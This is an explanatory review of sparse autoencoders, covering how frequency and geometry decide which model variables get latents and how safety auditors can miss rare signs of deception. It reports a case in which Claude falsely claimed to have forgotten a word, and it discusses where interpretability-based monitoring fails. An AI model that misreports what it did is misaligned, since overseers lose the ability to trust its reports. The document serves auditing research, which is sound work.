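# Can Unsupervised Decompositions See Rare or Always-On Variables That Matter for AI Safety?

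## How sparse decompositions work and why frequency could matter

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to break the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, into many separate units. The method is unsupervised, so nobody specifies in advance which properties the units should correspond to. It comes from sparse dictionary learning, a family of techniques that describe each item in a dataset as a combination of a few elements from a large set. Researchers began applying SAEs to language models around 2023, and some now use them to audit models for hidden or unwanted goals or behaviour.

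SAEs may find some variables more easily than others, possibly because of how often each variable is active. A variable is any property that the model represents internally, such as the topic of a text, a position in a sentence or the likelihood that the model is being tested. A variable that matters for safety may be active on one token (a word or piece of a word) in ten million, or on almost every token of a conversation, and SAEs are poorly suited to both extremes.

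### Known and unknown variables

Auditors who already suspect a particular variable can train a linear probe, a simple classifier, to detect it. They collect texts with and without the variable, label them, record the model's internal activity on each, and fit the probe to predict the label from that activity. The probe covers only that variable. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes this approach as starting from a human concept and looking for the part of the network that matches it. With an SAE, researchers work in the opposite direction, first splitting up the network's activity and then asking what each piece does.

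For variables that somebody can name, probes usually do at least as well as SAEs. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025), a paper on using SAEs to discover unknowns, reviews two large comparisons. Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers for 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and found no advantage in reading SAE units instead of the model's own activity. Wu and colleagues tested the detection of 500 concepts, and four simpler methods beat the SAE. Peng and colleagues suggest that this is because an SAE only approximates the model's activity and so loses some information. They argue that SAEs are useful for a different job, listing concepts that nobody specified. Auditors need this, but it is also where failures are hardest to detect, because nobody has labels for a variable that nobody thought of.

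### Activations, directions and superposition

At each layer, a language model computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Most work on SAEs assumes that each variable has its own direction in the space of activations, and that an activation is roughly the sum of the directions of the variables present, each scaled by the variable's strength. The variables can't simply be read off from individual numbers in the list, because single neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more variables than it has dimensions, so some of their directions must overlap. Older methods such as principal component analysis cannot separate all of these variables, because they return at most as many directions as there are dimensions.

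Superposition causes little error only when the variables are seldom active together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. Two variables, $f_1$ and $f_2$, each independently equal 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The network stores both in a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. A nonlinear decoder can take the positive part of $h$ as $f_1$ and the negative part as $f_2$. It fails only when both variables are active, which happens with probability $p^2$, because $h$ is then 0. The decoder recovers a share $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each variable's variance, which is about 99 percent at $p = 0.01$ but only a third at $p = 0.4$. The best linear decoder recovers half of the variance whatever $p$ is, so a poor score from a linear probe does not prove that a variable is absent. The example also suggests that a network can pack rare variables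 most tightly, so those are the variables an auditor most needs a method to unpack.

### The equations

An SAE tries to undo superposition by using many more units than the activation has dimensions, while keeping most of them at zero on any one token. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the standard version to Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from the developer Anthropic. For an activation $x$, the encoder computes a value for each unit, or latent, $i$:

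$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\mathrm{enc}}_i \cdot x + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the latents:

$$\hat{x} = b^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, W^{\mathrm{dec}}_i$$

Here $W^{\mathrm{dec}}_i$ is the direction that belongs to latent $i$, and the decoder bias $b^{\mathrm{dec}}$ is a fixed vector that enters the sum on every token. The latents and their directions together form the dictionary, and the number of latents is its width. Training adjusts all the weights and biases to minimise the average of

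$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|W^{\mathrm{dec}}_i\|$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Without the factor $\|W^{\mathrm{dec}}_i\|$, training could avoid the penalty by making the latent values tiny and the directions correspondingly long, which would not make anything sparser.

Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In all three, L0, the average number of latents active per token, was below 300, and the reconstruction explained at least 65 percent of the variance of the activations. The rest is reconstruction error, and no latent represents a variable that is only in that error.

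Three common designs enforce sparsity in different ways. The L1 design, which the equations above describe, adds a penalty proportional to each latent's value, which drives weak latents to zero. A TopK SAE keeps the K largest latent values on each token and sets the rest to zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) trained SAEs of this type on GPT-4. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) introduced the JumpReLU SAE, which has a threshold for each latent, sets values below it to zero, and penalises the number of active latents instead of their size. The L1 penalty has a known side effect called shrinkage, in which active latents come out weaker than an accurate reconstruction requires because smaller values lower the penalty.

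The sparsity setting can cause variables to disappear. Another paper titled *Position* (2025), on whether SAEs learn the same latents across training runs, considers an SAE that allows fewer active latents than there are variables present. Such an SAE must merge several variables into one latent or leave some out.

### Why rare variables lose out

The derivation in this paragraph is this reference's own. Consider a variable whose direction has length 1 and does not overlap with any other. It has size $a$ on a share $p$ of tokens and is 0 elsewhere. Without a latent for it, the SAE makes a squared error of $a^2$ on each of those tokens, so the variable adds $pa^2$ to the expected loss. Now give it a dedicated latent with value $f$ on the same tokens. The loss on each becomes $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest at $f = a - \lambda/2$, provided that $a$ exceeds $\lambda/2$. (The missing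 $\lambda/2$ is the shrinkage.) At that value the loss is $\lambda a - \lambda^2/4$. The latent therefore lowers the expected loss by

$$p\left(a^2 - \lambda a + \frac{\lambda^2}{4}\right) = p\left(a - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2$$

The condition $a > \lambda/2$ does not depend on frequency. When a variable meets this condition, giving it a latent lowers the loss, though only slightly if the variable is active on one token in a billion. The size of the reduction depends on frequency, which matters when there are fewer latents than variables.

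Suppose two variables both have size $a = 2$, and $\lambda = 1$. A latent for either variable lowers the loss by $2.25p$. If the first variable is active on 1 percent of tokens, its latent lowers the loss by 0.0225. If the second is active on one token in 100,000, its latent lowers the loss by 0.0000225. A dictionary with two free latents has the lowest loss when it covers both variables. With only one free latent, covering the common variable lowers the loss 1,000 times as much as covering the rare one. The rare variable would need a size of about 48 for its latent to lower the loss equally.

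The closest published parallel is *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025), which models how dictionaries scale. In the model's simplest form, every variable has size 1 and a latent lowers the loss by $p(1 - \lambda)$, which differs slightly from the formula above because the model does not let the latent shrink. A dictionary with $N$ latents then covers the $N$ most frequent variables, and a wider dictionary adds the next most frequent ones. If the frequency of the variable at rank $i$ falls off as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the total loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$, the kind of power law researchers observe when they train wider SAEs. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues also measured a link between a concept's frequency and the width at which it gets a latent.

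Common variables can also take more than one latent each. Some variables are curved, meaning they fill a loop or a surface instead of a single direction. The days of the week, for example, lie on a circle in some models. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points from a circle, the loss kept falling as the number of latents grew into the dozens, each covering a shorter arc. A frequent curved variable could therefore take up latents that would otherwise represent rare variables. In one of their simulations, a dictionary of 100 million latents represented only 3 million variables. They leave open whether this happens in real models, and some of their evidence suggests it may not. On toy shapes where the points also varied in their distance from the centre, extra latents stopped helping early on.

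All of this assumes that training finds the best allocation. That assumption is optimistic for rare variables, because a latent can learn a variable only from examples that contain it. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found no dedicated latent for purple underparts in a study of bird photographs, and attributed this to the very small number of birds with that feature in the data.

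There may be a great many such variables. Chris Olah argued in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that a dictionary with 13 million latents had captured only a small fraction of the model's variables. It had latents for some neighbourhoods of San Francisco, yet Claude could answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Assuming at least a hundred such places per neighbourhood, Olah estimated that there were at least a hundred times as many variables as latents, and suggested that dictionaries may never recover the rarest ones. The argument is informal, and a model might answer a question about an intersection by combining directions for the two streets, without having a separate direction for the intersection.

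### Variables that are active on most tokens

An SAE assumes that only a few variables matter on any one token. A variable that is active on most tokens breaks this assumption. In the example above, a latent for a variable of size 2 adds 0.015 to the expected sparsity penalty if it is active on 1 percent of tokens, and 1.35 if it is active on 90 percent. In a TopK SAE, the same latent would occupy one of the K places almost all the time, leaving fewer for variables particular to the token. A penalty on the number of active latents, as in JumpReLU, discourages dense latents less. The formula $p(a - \lambda/2)^2$ also doesn't apply to a variable that is active on most tokens, because the decoder bias can supply the constant part of the variable without a latent.

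The second difficulty is a lack of contrast, which a wider dictionary does not remove. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that if two variables always occur together in the data, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions. Suppose that throughout a dataset the model represents both that the conversation is a test and that the user is a software engineer. Only the sum of the two directions appears. One latent that points along the sum reconstructs the activation as well as two separate latents do, and it has a lower L1 penalty. If the directions are perpendicular and both variables have size $a$, the penalty is proportional to $\sqrt{2}a$ for the single latent and to $2a$ for the pair. An auditor who found the merged latent would have trouble telling which of the two properties it represented.

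Some of this activity may never reach the latents. Engels and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, model an activation as a sparse sum of directions plus a dense part that no small set of dimensions can capture. Even a successfully trained SAE can leave some of the dense part in its reconstruction error. This explanation of the error is a proposal, and nobody has yet broken the dense part down into identified variables.

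### The geometry that each design assumes

Whether a variable gets a usable latent depends on its shape as well as its frequency. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each SAE design assumes that concepts have a certain shape. A latent in a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE is active on one side of a flat boundary, so these designs suit concepts that a flat boundary can separate from all others. In a TopK SAE, the latents compete and each is active in a wedge around its direction, which suits concepts that differ in angle. Because K is the same for every token, TopK also suits data in which all concepts need about the same number of dimensions.

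Hindupur and colleagues tested this first on artificial clusters of points in a plane, each representing a concept. They scored latents by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a latent is active on most of the concept and on little else. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs scored 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the others, but at most 0.5 on a cluster that no straight line could separate. The team's own design, SpaDE, which compares each activation with learned reference points, scored 1 on both. In a second test, five clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions, and the TopK SAE explained 80 percent of a cluster's variance only when K was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions.

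*What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (2025), a plain-language summary by the same team, goes further and states that a latent will never activate for a concept with the wrong geometry. The two-dimensional experiment supports a weaker claim, since ReLU and JumpReLU latents did activate on the awkward cluster, but also on its neighbours. The tests also used mutually exclusive concepts, whereas many variables in a language model are active at the same time. Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that frequency explains why a variable has no clean latent. The cause may be the variable's geometry, and an SAE of a different design might find it at the same width.

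### Four ways to miss a variable

An auditor using an SAE can miss a variable in four ways: the dictionary has no latent for it, the latent is unreliable, the information is spread across many latents, or a good latent exists but nobody notices it.

The loss calculation predicts that a dictionary of limited width will lack latents for rare variables. The relevant frequency is how often a variable occurs in the SAE's training data, which can differ considerably from how often it occurs in use. Sharkey and colleagues cite a finding that SAEs trained on general pretraining text mostly lack good latents for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on text in chat format have them. They also mention a less troubling possible explanation for a missing latent, which is that the model does not represent the concept in the form the researcher has in mind.

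Unreliable latents are harder to spot because researchers usually name a latent by reading texts on which it fires. This checks only the latent's specificity, which Anthropic defines as the probability that the concept is present when the latent fires. It doesn't check sensitivity, the probability that the latent fires when the concept is present. (Statisticians call these precision and recall, respectively.) A latent can have perfect specificity and still fail to fire on nine out of ten texts that contain the concept.

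To measure sensitivity, Anthropic had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 short snippets of text for their relevance to concepts with well-known latents in Claude 3 Sonnet. The latents for brain science, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions did not fire on most of the snippets rated highly relevant to them. For example, the brain science latent did not fire on a passage about the growth of axons in the central nervous system. A fourth concept, the Golden Gate Bridge, was too rare in the sample to test.

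A later test found a milder problem. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new texts similar to those that activate a given latent, in SAEs for Google's open model Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 latents with good descriptions, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. The two results are compatible because Anthropic measured latents against broad names that people had given them, while Tian and colleagues used texts modeled on the latents' own examples. Some of the failures to fire in the Anthropic test probably occurred because the names were too broad.

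Average sensitivity in the later test fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in dictionaries of 1 million. Widening a dictionary to catch rarer variables thus seems to reduce reliability. But the test excluded every latent with fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens, so it does not cover the rare latents that an auditor might care about most.

One known cause of low sensitivity is absorption, which Shi and colleagues describe, citing Chanin and colleagues. In an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a latent for words that begin with S did not activate on the word "short". A separate latent for "short" activated instead and also encoded the first letter. Using one latent instead of two lowers the sparsity penalty and leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so training can favour such gaps. Examining only the texts that activate the S latent would not reveal them.

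Scattering keeps a variable's information in the dictionary but spreads it across several latents. In the Anthropic test, other latents were often active on the snippets that the well-known latent missed, which suggests that several latents covered the topic together. Shi and colleagues report a more extreme case in the small model GPT-2, where a simple two-way distinction about position in a sentence was spread over at least ten latents. Each was active on a small set of prompts with no evident common meaning, and the sets hardly overlapped. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes how an SAE can also spread a curved variable across a group of latents whose directions jointly contain the curve, so that no single latent represents the whole variable. A probe can combine such latents if labels are available, but someone who reads latents one at a time has little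 reason to group them.

The remaining failure is in how people interpret the latents. A dictionary with millions of latents is too large to read, so researchers have language models describe each latent from the texts that activate it most strongly. But a plausible description is too easy to find. Shi and colleagues recount an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues on BERT, an older language model, in which annotators looked for a common pattern in the sentences that scored highest along a given direction. They found one in 80 percent of cases for real coordinates of the model and in 82 percent for random directions, against 14 percent for sentences picked at random. A latent that tracks deception could be confidently labeled as something harmless, such as dialogue in novels, and an auditor searching the labels would miss it. For a rare latent, the sample may contain no examples to label.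 If the latent is active on one token in ten million, a sample of 2 million tokens, the size that Tian and colleagues used, has about a four in five chance of containing no example of it.

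## Claude 3 Sonnet: which boroughs and chemical elements have a latent

If dictionaries cover common variables first, the concepts without latents should mostly be those that rarely appear in the training text. Templeton and colleagues were the first to measure this, in their 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet. They took lists of familiar things, such as London boroughs and chemical elements, and checked which had a latent. All three of their dictionaries were for the model's middle layer. Many latents in the larger two never fired, so the three dictionaries had about 1.0, 2.7 and 12 million live latents.

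### How the team counted concepts

For each concept, the team gave Claude 3 Sonnet a short prompt ending with it, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and kept the five latents that were most active on the last token. The model then wrote an explanation of what each latent responds to, and a human rater read the explanations. The concept counted as present if an explanation gave it, or some part of it, as the most important thing the latent responds to. Feynman would only just count as present if the explanation was "mid-20th-century physicists, especially Feynman", and would not count if "especially" were replaced with "such as".

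When asked, Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name tens of streets in many of them. Yet the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60 percent of the 32 boroughs, which left about 13 without one. A model can evidently answer detailed questions about something that has no latent of its own.

The count could be too low, because a latent might exist without being among the five strongest. The team noticed that the strongest latents on a prompt often respond to syntax, punctuation or single words. In another experiment, they asked the model for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. A latent for California was among the five with the largest effect on the answer, but ranked 97th by strength across the prompt. The problem is probably smaller for the boroughs, since those prompts named the borough, while the Bryant prompt never mentioned California.

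The count could also be too high, because a concept may be counted as present even if its latent usually fires on something else. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique of the study, points out that the "Golden Gate Bridge" latent gets its name from the texts on which it fires most strongly. According to the critic's reading of Anthropic's ratings, the bridge is irrelevant to a typical text on which the latent fires.

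### The frequency threshold

To find out why some concepts had latents and others did not, the team studied four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and foods (fruits and vegetables). They chose 100 to 200 concepts in each, both common and rare, all with single-word names that have few other meanings. They estimated each concept's frequency by searching text similar to the SAE's training data for the name with a space on either side.

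Elements that came up often almost always had a latent, and those that came up rarely or never did not. Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts. In a dictionary with $N$ live latents, a concept became more likely than not to have a latent at a frequency slightly below $1/N$, and this threshold was similar in all four categories. The table uses $1/N$ for the three dictionaries, so the true thresholds were slightly lower than the values shown.

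| Latents | Live latents | Threshold frequency | Mentions per billion tokens at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million tokens | about 970 |
| 4 million | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million tokens | about 370 |
| 34 million | 12 million | 1 in 12 million tokens | about 83 |

The probability that a concept has a latent follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of its frequency, so some concepts below the threshold have a latent and some above it do not. When the team rescaled the frequencies by the number of live latents, the curves for the three dictionaries roughly coincided.

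A concept that appears once in a billion tokens is about 80 times rarer than the threshold of the largest dictionary. Templeton and colleagues infer that a dictionary would need on the order of a billion live latents to have one for such a concept. If only about a third of its latents were live, as in the largest dictionary, it would need nearly 3 billion. If an SAE also needs a fixed number of examples of each concept to learn it, the training data must grow in proportion to the number of latents. Compute rises with the product of the two, so increasing both 80-fold would take more than 6,000 times as much compute. The team thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding every variable, and expected that finding them all would take much more compute than training Claude.

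"Scaling Monosemanticity" also speculates that the threshold reflects Zipf's law. In many collections, including the words of a language, the $n$th most common item is about $1/n$ as common as the most common one. If a dictionary with $N$ live latents covers the $N$ most common concepts, the rarest one it covers has a frequency proportional to $1/N$. That would explain why the threshold falls as dictionaries grow, but not why it is so close to $1/N$.

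### Name counts, training data and combinations of latents

Counting names is a crude way to measure how often a model represents a concept. The search counted every use of "lead" as a mention of the metal. It also missed names followed by a comma or full stop, and passages that discuss a concept without naming it. These errors could easily shift the threshold by some factor. They matter less for the comparison between dictionaries, because the counts were the same for all three.

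The SAEs' training data closely resembled Claude's, so concepts that were rare in one were rare in the other. An obscure element might lack a latent because the SAE was trained on too few examples of it, or because Claude never formed a clear direction for it. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that the study can't separate these explanations. Collecting more examples for the SAE would help only in the first case.

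A later experiment shows that the SAE's own training data affects which latents it learns. In Anthropic's September 2024 update, Trenton Bricken and colleagues looked for latents specific to biological weapons and found few, even in the dictionary of 34 million. The most relevant ones concerned materials for dangerous or illegal items in general, such as bombs and recreational drugs. They then added synthetic texts about biological weapons to the SAE's training data. The latent that best predicted harmful biology prompts now responded to text about modifying pathogens, and another important one responded to text about the dispersal of viral particles. Claude had not changed, so it must already have represented at least some of this information. But this method works only if someone knows which topic to add. The post *domain specific saes* cites the billion-token estimate as a reason to train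 small dictionaries on a single domain, which also requires knowing which domain to choose.

Several latents can also specify a concept that has no latent of its own. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, a latent for large cities that are not capitals and a latent for places in New York State would together identify New York City. The dictionary might therefore preserve information about a borough that has no latent.

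Evidence from image models suggests that such combinations are common. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* compared latents with human labels for bird features and everyday objects. In all four SAE designs tested, groups of up to three latents matched the labels better than the best single latent. The groups still matched the labels much less well than a linear probe did, so some of the information was missing or took more than three latents to express. Nobody has made the same comparison for the boroughs.

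### Olah's dark matter

In Anthropic's July 2024 update, Chris Olah called the rare variables the "dark matter" of neural networks. His estimate of a hundred variables for each of 13 million latents comes to 1.3 billion variables. By the threshold rule, a dictionary that covered them all would need latents for concepts that appear about once in 1.3 billion tokens.

Besides the San Francisco example, Olah gives two reasons to expect many rare variables. First, Claude can describe who Olah is, but Anthropic's dictionaries were far from having a latent for him, and the same is presumably true of many other people. Second, a model may have variables that serve only to reproduce particular passages of memorised text, and these could be numerous and extremely rare.

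Olah compares dictionary learning to a telescope. Early dictionaries showed only the brightest stars, and better ones show fainter stars, but most of the universe may stay invisible unless researchers find methods that are orders of magnitude more efficient. He considers finding such methods possible but very uncertain. He also remarks that rare variables are less important because they are uncommon. This is reasonable for explaining most of what a model does, but less so for an audit, where the behaviour of interest may occur only once in millions of conversations.

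This argument is indirect because it infers variables from what Claude knows. Examining the dictionaries' reconstruction error is more direct, since variables without latents should contribute to that error.

### What the reconstruction error contains

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) did this in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* for publicly available SAEs on the open models Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They use "dark matter" more broadly than Olah does, to mean everything a dictionary fails to reconstruct, whatever the cause.

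For about 247,000 activations $x$, they calculated the error $x - \hat{x}$. They then fitted a linear function of $x$ to predict the error, using 150,000 activations for fitting and the rest for testing. Depending on the SAE, the function explained between 15 and 72 percent of the variance of the error. A second linear function explained 70 to 95 percent of the variance of the error's squared length, so the errors are far from random.

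Their explanation divides the error into three parts:

$$x - \hat{x} = \sum_{i > m} w_i y_i + \mathrm{Dense}(x) + \mathrm{Introduced}(x)$$

The sum contains the variables that the SAE has not learned, each with direction $y_i$ and strength $w_i$. These are the rarer variables, since under the model's assumption the SAE has learned the $m$ most common ones. $\mathrm{Dense}(x)$ is the part of the activation that is not sparse. $\mathrm{Introduced}(x)$ comes from the SAE's errors in reconstructing the variables it has learned. A linear function can recover the unlearned variables and the dense part if they lie mostly outside the directions of the learned variables. It can't recover the introduced part well, because the SAE is nonlinear.

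As dictionaries grew, the linearly predictable part of the error shrank, as expected if wider dictionaries learn more of the missing variables. This agrees with the results from Claude. At the middle layers, the rest of the error stayed roughly constant as long as the average number of active latents did not change. At some other layers, it fell a little. The team also estimated that some linearly predictable error would remain at any width, which they attribute to the dense part.

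To check that the two kinds of error differ, Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each. The SAE trained on the linearly predictable error left 54 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 59 percent for the SAE trained on the other error, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points higher on interpretability. These differences are in the expected direction but small, so splitting the error this way probably does not cleanly separate missing variables from everything else.

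The team also found that larger dictionaries do poorly on the same tokens as smaller ones. Engels and colleagues think this happens because the dense and introduced parts hardly change with width, so the tokens where they are large remain difficult for every dictionary. Olah's view might suggest instead that those tokens contain rare variables no dictionary has learned. On Engels and colleagues' account, much of the remaining error has little to do with rare variables.

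A small error also would not show that few variables are missing, because a variable active on one token in a billion adds almost nothing to the average error. The combined effect of such rare variables depends on how quickly frequency falls from one variable to the next. Suppose frequencies follow the same power law as before, $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the list of variables is infinite. If $\alpha = 0.34$, variables beyond the 12 million most common account for only 0.3 percent of all occurrences. If $\alpha = 0.07$, they account for 31 percent. Michaud and colleagues derive both values of $\alpha$ from measurements of how language models improve with size, a method they call highly speculative.

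### Whether curved variables use up the latents

Rare variables might also lack latents because the latents go to common curved variables instead, which is the main concern of Michaud and colleagues. Whether this happens depends on $\alpha$ and on a second number, $\beta$. When $n$ latents represent one curved variable, the loss on that variable falls as $n^{-\beta}$, so if $\beta$ is small, the loss falls slowly and extra latents stay useful for longer.

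The number of variables a dictionary finds grows in proportion to its number of latents, $N$, if $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, but only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$ if $\beta$ is smaller. In the second case, a shrinking share of the latents goes to new variables. For points on spheres with six to eight dimensions, the team measured $\beta \approx 0.05$. With $\alpha = 0.34$, a dictionary ten times as large would find only about six times as many variables.

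The problem may be milder when points lie at varying distances from the centre, where about two latents per dimension were enough. Michaud and colleagues consider this case more realistic because a variable's strength can vary.

They also looked for crowding in real dictionaries, where many latents on one curved variable should point in almost the same direction. They found few such latents in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, where some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 that were nearly parallel to another latent. In the one dictionary they examined, every such neighbour was dead. An image model, Inception-v1, had many more near-parallel latents, but these may just be duplicates.

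The thresholds from Claude allow another test, which neither paper carries out. Without absorption, the rarest variable that a dictionary finds has a rank proportional to $N$ and a frequency proportional to $N^{-(1+\alpha)}$. With absorption, its rank is proportional to $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$, so its frequency is proportional to $N^{-(1+\beta)}$. The largest Claude dictionary had about 11 times as many live latents as the smallest. If $\alpha = 0.34$, the threshold should fall about 26-fold without absorption, but only about 13-fold with absorption and $\beta = 0.05$. Templeton and colleagues found that it fell roughly 11-fold.

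This result is consistent with absorption, but also with no absorption and an $\alpha$ close to zero, which is the value Zipf's law implies. Measurements on Gemma's SAEs point toward the second explanation. Michaud and colleagues ranked the latents by how often they fire and found that frequency falls with rank to the power of $-0.57$ to $-0.74$. The exponent in their model is $-(1+\alpha)$, so these slopes correspond to an $\alpha$ below zero, not the 0.5 to 0.7 that they inferred. However, absorption would distort the frequencies of latents, which is one reason they are an imperfect guide to the frequencies of variables.

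The two explanations have different consequences for an auditor. If $\alpha$ is close to zero, there are very many rare variables, and wider dictionaries will keep finding them, though the width needed will grow steeply and predictably. If curved variables absorb the latents, much of the extra width is wasted and a different SAE design might do better. Claude's dictionaries show signs of both new concepts and finer divisions of old ones. A single latent for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary corresponds to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Latents for earthquakes appear nearby in the two larger dictionaries but have no counterpart in that region of the smallest.

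### From place names to deception

Deception is a broader concept than a borough or a chemical element, and it has no fixed name. It appears in novels, news reports, court cases and ordinary conversation, so it is probably far more frequent than any single borough. If so, the threshold rule would predict a latent for it even in a small dictionary.

Templeton and colleagues' smallest dictionary had one latent for secrecy, one for inner conflict, and one for openness and honesty. The largest had latents for manipulation, sudden betrayal, and biding one's time while hiding one's strength. A single latent can also cover a wide range of cases. One in the smallest dictionary fired on many kinds of programming error in three programming languages, including misspelled variable names and division by zero, but not on a spelling mistake in ordinary English.

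These examples do not show how many safety-relevant concepts have latents. The team found most of the examples by writing prompts about a concept they already had in mind and checking which latents activated. They had no complete list of safety-relevant concepts, as they did for the elements, so they could not count the concepts that lack a latent. That count can be complete only in experiments on artificial data, where researchers know every variable in advance.

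*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* made a rough comparison of the safety-relevant latents that Anthropic listed for its smallest and largest dictionaries. It found related latents on the largest dictionary's list for only 7 of the 22 listed for the smallest, and concluded that SAEs do not reliably find the same concepts. But a commenter doubted that Anthropic's lists were complete, and the tally does seem too strict. It gives no counterpart for a latent about betrayal and friends turning on each other, although *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes a latent for treacherous turns in the largest dictionary.

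A more serious difficulty is that text about deception differs from a model deceiving someone. The strongest examples for the latent about biding one's time were mostly lines about revenge and armed struggle, apparently from stories and film dialogue. The SAEs' training data contained no conversations in the format Claude uses with its users. Suppose the topic of deception appears on one token in 10,000, while the model's representation of deceiving its current user appears on one in 10 billion. By the threshold rule, even the smallest dictionary would have a latent for the topic, but the largest would almost certainly have none for deceiving the current user. An auditor would have to hope that the topic latent also fires when the model deceives its user.

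Templeton and colleagues express that hope themselves. Their latents often fired both on abstract discussion of a concept and on concrete instances of it. For example, one latent fired on discussions of security vulnerabilities and on vulnerable code. Some latents also fired on relevant images, although the SAEs were trained only on text. If this holds generally, training on text that discusses deception might be enough to produce a latent that detects actual deception.

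"Scaling Monosemanticity" examined one case of untruthful behaviour. When a user asked Claude to forget a word, it claimed to have done so, although the word was still in the conversation and Claude could not erase it. A latent for inner conflict was active just before the answer. When the team set this latent to twice its normal maximum, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not forget. The team noted that they might not have predicted the latent's role in advance, which is the kind of discovery auditors want from an unsupervised method. But they already knew the answer was untrue. The latent also fires on dilemmas in fiction, so an auditor could not have concluded from its activity alone that Claude was being untruthful.

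Situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, raises the same problem. The team asked Claude questions such as "How do you feel?" and set aside latents that also responded to a question about the weather. The remaining latents included one for artificial intelligence becoming self-aware and threatening humanity, and one for fictional characters who realise they are in a story. Both topics are related to situational awareness, but neither latent shows that Claude has recognised its own circumstances. Templeton and colleagues warn that a latent for dangerous AI might be active just because Claude is explaining that its training made it harmless.

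The results for place names therefore probably understate the chance that a broad concept such as deception has a latent. They may be a better guide to whether specific forms of deception have one. The work on biological weapons found the same pattern, with latents for dangerous materials in general but few for the details until the team added texts about them.

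## Dead latents in very large dictionaries

Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary had no latent for about 13 London boroughs, even though nearly 22 million of its latents were dead, meaning that they never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2 percent of latents were dead in the dictionary with 1 million latents, 35 percent in the one with 4 million and 65 percent in the one with 34 million. The increase from 4 to 34 million added about 29 million latents, but only about 9 million live ones.

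Earlier work on dead latents suggests that training often switches latents off before they come to represent anything, which could explain why the other 20 million were idle. The missing boroughs are evidence against the more reassuring explanation, that Claude had few variables left to find.

### The ultra-rare cluster in early dictionaries

Anthropic first ran into the problem on a much smaller language model, with one layer and 512 neurons. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on this model. In many of the dictionaries, the latents fell into two groups by how often they fired. In one example, latents in the more frequent group typically fired on about one token in 100,000, and those in the rarer group on about one in 10 million. Almost all the latents in the more frequent group were interpretable, but almost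 none in the rarer group were. The team called the rarer group the ultralow density cluster and thought it was an artifact of training.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replicated the work and found that more than half of his latents were in this cluster. Their encoder directions, which determine when a latent fires, were almost identical, and a second training run from a different random start produced the same shared direction. Their decoder directions, which determine what a latent adds to the reconstruction, looked random. Latents for thousands of rare variables would need different encoder directions, so these latents probably did not detect rare variables.

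Anthropic proposed an explanation in February 2024. If a latent's decoder direction matches nothing useful in the data, the latent worsens the reconstruction and adds to the sparsity penalty whenever it fires, so training reduces its encoder weights until it hardly fires. The remaining weights are on a few neurons that are weakly active across the whole dataset. Because the SAE subtracts a fixed vector from every activation before encoding it, these neurons give the encoder nearly the same nonzero input on every token. Weights of the opposite sign turn that input into a constant negative contribution, which helps keep the latent off. On this account, the failed latents share a direction because they all acquire this pattern of weights.

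On this account, the L1 penalty kills latents before they learn a useful direction, and the number of dead latents is a poor guide to how many variables the model has. Bricken and colleagues' own dictionaries support the second point. As they added latents, they kept finding rarer interpretable ones, so even the one-layer model still had undiscovered variables while many latents were dead.

### Resampling and ghost gradients

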